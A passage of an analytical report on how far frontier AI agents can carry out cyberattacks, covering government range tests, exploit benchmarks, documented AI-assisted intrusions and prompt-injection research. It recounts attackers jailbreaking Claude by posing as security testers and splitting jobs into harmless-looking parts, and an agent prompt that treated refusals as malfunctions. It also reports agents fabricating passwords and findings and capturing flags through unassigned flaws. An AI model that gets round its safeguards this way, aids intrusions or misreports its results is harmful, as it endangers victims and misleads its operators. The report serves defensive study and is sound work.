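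A mistake in the range's router weakens the result. It let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. The runs therefore show what the Astra models can do from inside a network, but provide little evidence of whether they can break into one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though the same flaw was presumably available to it.

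### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also has a suite of shorter tasks, each testing a skill such as web exploitation. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, and it timed experts on more than a third of them. It uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the longest task, measured in expert time, that the model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

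In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the earlier rate, the length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from data that the research non-profit METR collected on software engineering tasks.

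Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend, but the suite has too few hard tasks to measure by how much. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. Without that cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete.

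In December, AISI said there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That statement is weaker if models have already reached the maximum score on the tests that would reveal a slowdown. Results on the Zero Energy range show that progress continued after April, but a range can't be used to measure the rate of progress if one generation of models never solves it and the next always does.

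### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that OpenAI was running when its agents reached Hugging Face, tests agents on one part of an intrusion, exploiting a known vulnerability. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system). For each one, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have.

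To score a success, the agent must first submit the flag, a freshly generated secret on the target that it can reach only by running such code. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Capturing the flag through an easier flaw nearby does not count as a success.

With a limit of two hours per task and the targets' standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable, so the highest possible score is unknown. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than it looks, because Mythos Preview had adjusted instructions and only a Claude-based judge scored its runs. When the researchers checked their judges against human experts on 58 runs, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both in the agent's favour, and the GPT-5.5 judge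 made none. Such errors could hardly account for the tenfold gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

In one run, GPT-5.4 received an input that tripped an internal check in a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. A script that replayed the input would have achieved nothing. The agent worked out what the bug depended on and changed the input until the normal version read memory out of bounds. It examined that memory, then tried and failed to read the flag directly. It then extended the out-of-bounds read in stages until it could run a command of its choice.

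Agents also captured the flag by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one, GPT-5.5 in 90 runs and Mythos Preview in 69. These runs did not count as successes, but they are at least as informative. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched for another way in. In a few of those cases it wrote and ran a fuzzer, a decision that a person used to make.

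The models also differ in how long they keep making progress. Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour.

Ordinary defences still blocked most of these exploits. Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with standard protections on, such as placing code and data at unpredictable memory addresses. Successes fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview, from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5, and from 54 to 3 for GPT-5.4. The V8 exploit just described also stopped working.

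### Finding unknown flaws

ExploitGym gives the agent a flaw to exploit, while Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives it a security objective and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. The agent may have to find a zero-day, or exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

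The flaws Astra found included a memory error in the latest release of a widely used open-source database. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could use the error to run commands on that server. Astra found another in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

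Irregular is right to withhold the details while the makers fix the flaws, but this prevents outsiders from checking how hard the flaws were to find. Its difficulty grades are predictions and a rough guide at best, since Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges but only 30 percent of the "Medium" ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

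### Alarms and defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. It can try a hundred passwords in a minute, which in a real company might prompt someone to respond. AISI said after the April tests that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Newer tests add some of the missing defences. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI investigates alerts or cuts off suspicious connections. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, a significant omission in an exercise about stealing a credential. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of test networks, includes defences on individual machines, and some models disguised their attack code well enough to get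 past them. A few academic ranges now set AI defenders against AI attackers.

Evasion seems to be the skill that has improved least. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from its predecessor's 85 percent, but its evasion score rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Good tools can also detect agents in practice. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of several models on a copy of AISI's own cloud systems. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the activity as a security event, but a more advanced one flagged the agents' repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

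Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), interpreted the Zero Energy results similarly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Many of those networks have no capable security team.

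### The case for a difference of degree

The evidence favours treating AI agents as new if the test is their properties. Agents abandoned a planned route and devised another in ExploitGym and in Zero Energy, and no earlier software did that on real programs and networks. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that AI has automated the work of a hacker, which makes no difference to defence because human hackers have always improvised and defenders have dealt with them for decades.

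The flaws look familiar. Two of the three finds that Irregular describes are memory errors, a broad class that includes the flaw Morris exploited in the finger service. Agents that got past standard defences in ExploitGym often used tricks that security researchers had already published. Zero Energy is a partial exception, since AISI describes original research there, but the advice that followed was to patch, reduce exposure and protect administrators' accounts, and Haigh himself said that none of it was new.

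Sceptics also point out that, when shown the right code, smaller or older models can identify some of the flaws that the newest models found. This shows that recognising a flaw takes less skill than the announcements imply, but not that the smaller models could have found the flaws unaided, because whoever chose the code had already done most of the searching.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw nine times in ten, but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the sound functions. Over the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms, which would take an engineer 500 hours to dismiss at an hour each. A model with the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces about 10 false alarms. A test that used only the flawed function would not distinguish the two models.

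AISI had this problem even with leading models. When it used a coding agent to look for vulnerabilities in AISI's own source code, the agent produced more "high" and "critical" reports than any other method tried. An experienced engineer then found that many were less serious than the agent claimed, or impossible to exploit. This method took the most human time, although it had seemed to need the fewest resources. Agents that could test their guesses on the running system gave more conclusive results.

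ExploitGym also bears on the dispute. It points every model at the right flaw, yet Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. If pointing a model at the right flaw were most of the work, their scores would be close together.

Cheaper models are nevertheless catching up quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. So a capability that only the newest model has is likely to be cheap and widely available within a year, which weakens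 the claim that any particular model is special. The capability remains just as dangerous, and people can strip the safeguards from an open model.

The sceptics' best point is that defenders can use the same models. In AISI's cloud exercise, a model found a five-step chain that an ordinary user could follow to reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150, and the whole project cost under £1,000 in model fees. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain, and they closed the hole before anyone used it. An organisation can also give its own agent the source code and an account on the system, which an outside attacker usually lacks.

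Defenders have to fix the weaknesses they find, while an attacker needs only one that has been left open, so defenders have more work even when both sides have the same tools. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, says in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* that his most under-appreciated worry is AI revealing more weaknesses than organisations can sort and repair. He expects a better outcome eventually, after a painful period for those who can't use AI in their defence.

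### When a cheaper attack defeats a defence

A large enough change of degree can still meet the test of defences if a defence works only because attackers are short of some resource. Many small organisations have relied on such a defence without choosing it. Their security is poor, but skilled attackers have not thought them worth the effort.

An attack pays if p × V is greater than c, where V is what the intruder expects to gain from a successful break-in, p is the chance of success and c is the cost of an attempt. The victim must therefore be worth more than c/p. For an expert who needs 20 hours at $100 an hour and succeeds half the time, that threshold is $4,000. If an agent has the same chance of success at $170 a run, close to the median cost in Zero Energy, the threshold drops to $340. The expert's pay and the success rate are invented, but with any similar numbers, a large group of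 victims who used to be safe because they weren't worth attacking no longer are.

This effect is smaller for intruders who want money because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, making money from a break-in is the hard part. Suppose turning each break-in into cash takes another $3,000 of work that an agent can't do. The threshold then falls from $7,000 to $3,340, so cheaper hacking cuts the threshold roughly in half instead of by more than nine-tenths. An intruder who wants to destroy data or steal secrets doesn't have that extra cost.

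Skill used to be scarce as well. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people eight hours to solve hacking exercises with chatbots running the best models of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant help, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises, even among participants with technical backgrounds. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that runs Anthropic's models as agents. With Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from plain instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking.

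The researchers typed those instructions themselves, so the experiment shows that the agent needed little expertise from its user, but it did not test whether actual novices would get the same results. Still, the agent did the troubleshooting that Metasploit left to the novice. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target. They warn that this could speed up attacks and complicate attribution, since investigators may find two intruders' work in what looks like one intrusion.

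Safeguards on commercial models restore some of the cost and skill barriers that agents remove. With OpenAI's default filters on, every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym failed, usually before the agent had used any tools. This result doesn't show how well the filters would hold up against real attackers trying to get around them, and attackers can also use open-weight models instead. Haigh expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

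Defenders have also counted on attacks taking time. Thapa and colleagues list a shorter response window among the main consequences of AI-driven attacks on infrastructure, and they propose judging a system by the time between detecting a problem and containing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, a company could lose its research network overnight, before its staff read the alerts at nine in the morning.

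Round-the-clock monitoring, or a rule that automatically isolates a machine, could restore that lost protection. Similarly, patching within hours, which the NCSC now recommends, could make up for faster exploits. Technical barriers also remain useful, since standard protections stopped most of the working exploits in ExploitGym. AI has raised the standard that all these defences must meet, but they can still work.

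Relying on attackers not to bother is the defence that fails in principle. If an attempt costs an intruder almost nothing, a company can't make itself a less attractive target while it stays badly protected. It needs real security instead. The NCSC treats any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

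## Intrusions in which people directed the AI

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies, months before the models in AISI's network simulations were released. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002, attributes it to the Chinese state, and calls the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. People still decided to attack and chose the victims, so how much the AI contributed depends on what they could have done with earlier tools.

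### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers had built their own harness around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the harness split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This got them past Claude's refusal training, but the length of the attack eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

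People approved the main transitions: from scouting a target to breaking in, from finding passwords to using them deeper in the network, and from sorting the data to taking it. In one typical sequence, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

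Anthropic estimates that Claude did "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work". It inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't say what counts as a unit of work. If work were measured by clock time, Claude's share of both sequences would be between 86 and 99 percent, so the estimate is presumably based on something else as well.

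The "tactical" work also excludes building the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that this was the hardest part and that people did it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Suppose the attacks took 100 hours of tactical work, of which Claude did 85, and people had already spent 100 hours building the harness. Claude would have done 85 percent of the tactical work but about 43 percent of the total.

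At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic treats this speed as proof of autonomy. The rate rules out a person typing each request, but ordinary network scanners work much faster, so it is weak evidence of how much the model's judgement mattered. Some early coverage, including BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), gave the rate as thousands per second, which the full report does not support.

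The operators' working hours, however, suggest that the campaign moved at a human pace. Klein told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which Anthropic used as evidence of who they were. Agents that could carry on alone would probably have kept running after the operators stopped for the evening.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also makes the 80 to 90 percent figure harder to interpret, because time spent on made-up passwords counts toward the model's share of the activity but does no harm.

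### What the critics doubted

The report included no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that help defenders recognise an attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this and said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant quoted by The Stack described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others, which may have helped those organisations but didn't let anyone else check the report's account.

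Anthropic agrees that the tools were common. It says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing software and that the advance was in how the AI coordinated that software. Both sides can be right, because existing defences might well detect each tool even though the AI lets one operator run many more intrusions at once.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but raised the more important objection that nobody outside the company knew which tasks the AI had sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling". The closest thing to an answer was Klein's estimate that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but he did not explain how he arrived at that number.

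Other critics suspected that the report was advertising. The researcher Daniel Card, quoted in DigitPatrox, called it "marketing guff", though he also called AI "a super boost". Anthropic has an interest in describing its model as doing a whole team's work, and it ends the report by recommending that defenders use AI, which Anthropic sells. But it also discloses that attackers talked their way past Claude's safeguards and that Claude fabricated results, which a company would be unlikely to include in an advertisement.

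Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was watching for misuse. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, but they may have wanted the best tool they could get.

Later evidence supports the general pattern better than it supports this case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had achieved "productivity gains" from AI in late 2025, a much milder description. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. That fits a campaign in which people approved each major step, and it suggests that some headlines about GTG-1002 were premature.

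### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

GTG-1002 was well funded and well organised, so a campaign in early 2026 is better evidence of what AI adds for people with little skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These devices are firewalls that many organisations also use for remote access.

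The attackers looked for the devices' administrator login pages that were open to the internet and tried common passwords on them. The accounts had no second check, such as a code from a phone. Amazon saw no sign that the attackers exploited a flaw in the devices. They copied each device's settings, including passwords and a map of the network behind it, and used these to enter internal networks. In several organisations they took the complete database of employees' credentials. They also targeted backup servers, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

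The group used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and suggest commands. In one case, it gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a step-by-step plan to get into the remaining systems.

The attackers struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. They couldn't debug a failed exploit or think of another way in. In their own notes, they recorded patched services, closed ports and a victim whose main systems were "well-protected". They usually gave up and looked for an easier target.

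Earlier tools could have done the first part of this attack. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers with a built-in list of about 60 factory-set logins. The AI mattered more after the login, when the attackers had to sort hundreds of stolen settings files and find their way around unfamiliar networks. Amazon thinks an attack on this scale would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. A second login check, or a login page that outsiders couldn't reach, would probably have kept the group out.

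AWS had unusually good evidence because the attackers had left their plans, code and victims' details on an open server, so it could see their failures as well as their successes. It published two of the group's internet addresses but warned that such indicators had limited value, since professional testers use the same software. This partly weakens the complaint about GTG-1002, because a list of indicators might not have helped many defenders, although it would still have helped outsiders verify the account.

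### Agents that needed less help

The FortiGate group had to do its own troubleshooting. By the autumn of 2026, agents were doing much of it for their operators.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes Operation Snowball, which the security firm Malbear Labs reconstructed from more than 70 session transcripts. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its prompt was about 78,000 characters long and included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The agent attacked a telecom company and 13 organisations that the company hosted. The operator chose the target network, put three machines off-limits, and otherwise sent messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one exploit, the agent changed its approach without being asked, and when it lost a tool for moving traffic through the network, it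 wrote a replacement.

The agent reported reaching millions of patient records. It is unclear from Malbear's account whether anyone checked this with the victims. Claude's fabrications in 2025 are a good reason to treat an agent's own report as an unverified claim.

Another operator gave even fewer instructions. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating AI agents, and watched criminals use them. One hacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries a Reuters report. The agents then tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100. Successful intrusions typically took about 23 hours.

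Fagerland estimated that the model fees came to $5,000, or about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each break-in. On fees alone, any victim worth more than $50 was worth attacking, though that leaves out the hacker's time and the cost of turning a break-in into money. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* also presents the economics as what was new.

In a May 2026 campaign that the research group Unit 42 reconstructed, an agent attacked about 460 targets, but most of its autonomous attempts failed. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* reports confirmed data theft from three devices and control of 11 other systems, together about 3 percent of the targets.

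Google found its first case without a human in the loop on another server that attackers had left open. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The idea is older than language models. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues showed that a program could turn some Windows patches into exploits. The new system also used its exploits to attack working websites.

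Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds several cases from December 2025 to August 2026:

- A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild it until they couldn't. Microsoft had separately described the group's method of reaching victims through hotel Wi-Fi, which corroborates the method but not the AI's part in it.
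- Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code. In another operation, agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.
- A French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media outlets. With Claude's help, this one person exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and built a search engine for exposing political opponents' personal data.

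Nobody reran these campaigns without the AI, so the middle column below is an estimate.

| Campaign | What the same people could probably have done with earlier tools | Basic defence |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Snowball | Exploited the same known flaws, if they had the skill to continue after each block | Patches, one of them for a flaw from 2013, and new passwords in place of factory defaults |
| Cairn break-ins | Scanned every site for known flaws, but studied far fewer closely | Taking forgotten control panels off the internet; uncertain for the subtler flaws |
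| Exploits from patches | Targeted the same flaws days or weeks later | Installing patches within hours |
| GTG-20006 | Spied on similar targets, with more staff and longer delays after each detection | Blocking sign-ins from unknown devices, and detecting what malware does as well as what it looks like |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Stole the same kinds of data from fewer victims at a time | Keeping keys out of published apps and replacing exposed ones |
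| French hacktivist | Used exposed keys and pages, but probably not the WordPress flaw | A login on the exposed pages; no patch for the WordPress flaw |

Anthropic says that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. The WordPress exploit is consistent with this, because a new flaw can belong to an old class, but patching could not have stopped it. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) also reports the first criminal zero-day that Google believes was developed with AI. Basic defences would have prevented most of these intrusions, but not all.

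The best-documented cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Amazon, NorForge, Malbear and Google all got their information from servers that criminals had left open. More careful groups may get better results from AI, or they may use it less because current tools are easy to detect; Google says the agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity".

AI also makes it harder to tell who the attackers are. Investigators used to take a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state or a well-funded gang. Anthropic says this no longer works, because spies, criminals and a lone hacktivist all ran similar campaigns. The hacktivist used stolen keys to AI services for a month, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners.

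### Share of the work and share of the harm

The figure of 80 to 90 percent describes how much of the attackers' work the AI did, not how much of the harm it caused. To find out how much harm the AI added, an investigator has to compare the campaign with what the same people would have done without the AI.

A model's share of the work in an attack doesn't determine how many breaches it adds. Suppose a group attacks 30 companies and breaches five, with a model doing 85 percent of the work. If the group would have breached three in the same time with ordinary scanners and scripts, the model added two of the five breaches, or 40 percent. If the group couldn't have run any campaign without the model, the model added all five. If the group would have hired more hackers and breached the same five companies, the model added none and only saved the group some wages.

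Removing the people would also have prevented all five breaches, since nobody would have chosen the targets. Closing the security hole that let the attackers into each company would have prevented them too. Contributions measured by removing one cause at a time can therefore add up to more than 100 percent.

A step that takes little time can also determine most of the harm. In GTG-1002's database thefts, an operator spent as little as five minutes approving which data to take, but that approval determined what the spies got.

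The cases of 2026 confirm that greater AI autonomy does not always mean greater harm. Anthropic writes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes" and that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. In the Cairn campaign, agents did nearly everything, yet the known harm is modest. The machinery maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said that the hackers had reached only a separate site with product support information. Both companies have reason to play down the break-ins. According to NDTV's report, Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took.

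In August 2026, the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, against seven companies. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated that the AI had made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Many of the AI's commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions.

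If an AI instantly did 80 to 90 percent of a team's work, the team would finish five to ten times as fast. Sela's estimate implies that the AI made the hackers at most about one and a half times as fast. The estimate is one investigator's judgement, based on the hackers' conversations. It concerns different attackers and a different tool, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002. But it measures how much difference the AI made to the people using it, which can't be worked out from the AI's share of the work.

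## Weaknesses of AI systems that ordinary patches do not remove

Attackers can use an agent as a tool, but they can also attack the agent itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's NCSC, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model reads the line with everything else and may follow it, although the applicant has not broken into the recruiter's computers.

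In prompt injection, someone gets text in front of a model, and the model treats it as an instruction when the operator meant it only as material to read. In the indirect form, which matters most for agents, the text is in a document, web page or email that the agent reads while working for somebody else. The name dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers have known how to prevent for years.

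### Why the database fix does not carry over

SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up orders by surname. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting whatever the customer typed after the words "find orders where the surname is". The database receives a single string of text, in which punctuation marks the end of the surname. A visitor can therefore type punctuation that ends the surname early, followed by another command, which the database runs.

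A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately. The program first sends the command with a gap for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The surname then only fills that gap, so the database can compare it with other surnames but can't run it as a command.

| Step | Database with a parameterised query | Language model |
|---|---|---|
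| The operator states the task | The program sends a command with a gap | The program puts an instruction in the prompt |
| Outside text arrives | Separately, as a value | In the same sequence of tokens as the instruction |
| The system works out what to do | From the command alone, by fixed grammar | From all the text together, by predicting the next token |
| The outside text contains an order | The database treats it as an odd surname | The model may follow it |

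Developers label the parts of a prompt as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train models to respect the labels. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and nothing forces the model to act on them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the labels affect a model's internal activity. They trained a classifier to detect from that activity which label a piece of text carried. The training text was identical under every label, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

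They then gave an open OpenAI model a conversation about gardening that included passages of a model's reasoning. The classifier gave those passages an average 85 percent probability of being the model's own reasoning when the labels were correct, 83 percent when there were no labels, and 85 percent when everything was labelled as the user's words. The model's internal record of who was speaking followed the style of the text, and the labels hardly mattered. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

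Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never make the separation perfect. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that a method has to tell them apart from the model's internal state. The lowest error rate any method can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of text differ in the internal states they produce. It is 0 if they produce the same states equally often and 1 if they never produce the same state. At a distance of 0.98, even the best method for telling them apart would be wrong 1 percent of the time.

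The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether the distance is below 1. For single words out of context, it must be below 1, because a model starts from the same numbers for "send" whoever wrote it. For words in context, which matter more, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. The gardening experiment makes their assumption plausible. Like Cohen's proof about viruses, the result rules out a perfect defence but does not establish how often a good one would fail.

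### The confused deputy

David C concludes that prompt injection is fundamentally different from SQL injection. A database treats commands and data as different things, so developers can fix SQL injection by restoring a distinction that careless code had blurred. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. A user named the billing file to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

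The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission.

His solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", a term that here does not refer to a model's skills. Each capability works like a key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a key to their own output file, and they could not make it write to the billing records without a key to those too.

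An agent that handles someone's email resembles Hardy's compiler because it has the owner's authority over the inbox but reads messages from strangers who have none. The compiler always wrote debugging output for the user and statistics for the company, so a programmer could assign the right permissions to each task in advance. But a language model has to infer from the text whom it is acting for, and prompt injection corrupts that inference. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

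Some researchers see prompt injection as less of a break from earlier vulnerabilities. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) says the comparison with SQL injection has "real merit" and predicts that prompt injection will need a similar separation built into the architecture. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, the kind of memory error the Morris worm exploited, which engineers took roughly three decades to contain with layered defences. On that view, it is at an early stage of a similar process.

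*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, gives a good reason for doubting that it will end the same way. A surname never needs to be treated as a command, but a useful agent often has to follow instructions in a document, such as a guide to an unfamiliar software service. Perfectly separating instructions from data would block these useful instructions along with the malicious ones. An agent would need a reliable rule for deciding which instructions to follow, and nobody has developed one.

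### What adaptive tests have found

Many developers have tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals). They beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the developers had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

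*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test with an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that worked was ordinary code that checked the model's answers before the user saw them, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, it is easier for a program to find a known secret in an answer than to recognise a payment to the wrong person.

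The newest models resist indirect prompt injection much better than their predecessors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

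Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, because contestants saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would. But the rates also average over beginners and experts, so they understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same access. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a separate benchmark of very strong attacks, the same model failed 4.7 percent of the time when attackers had one attempt and 63 percent when they had 100.

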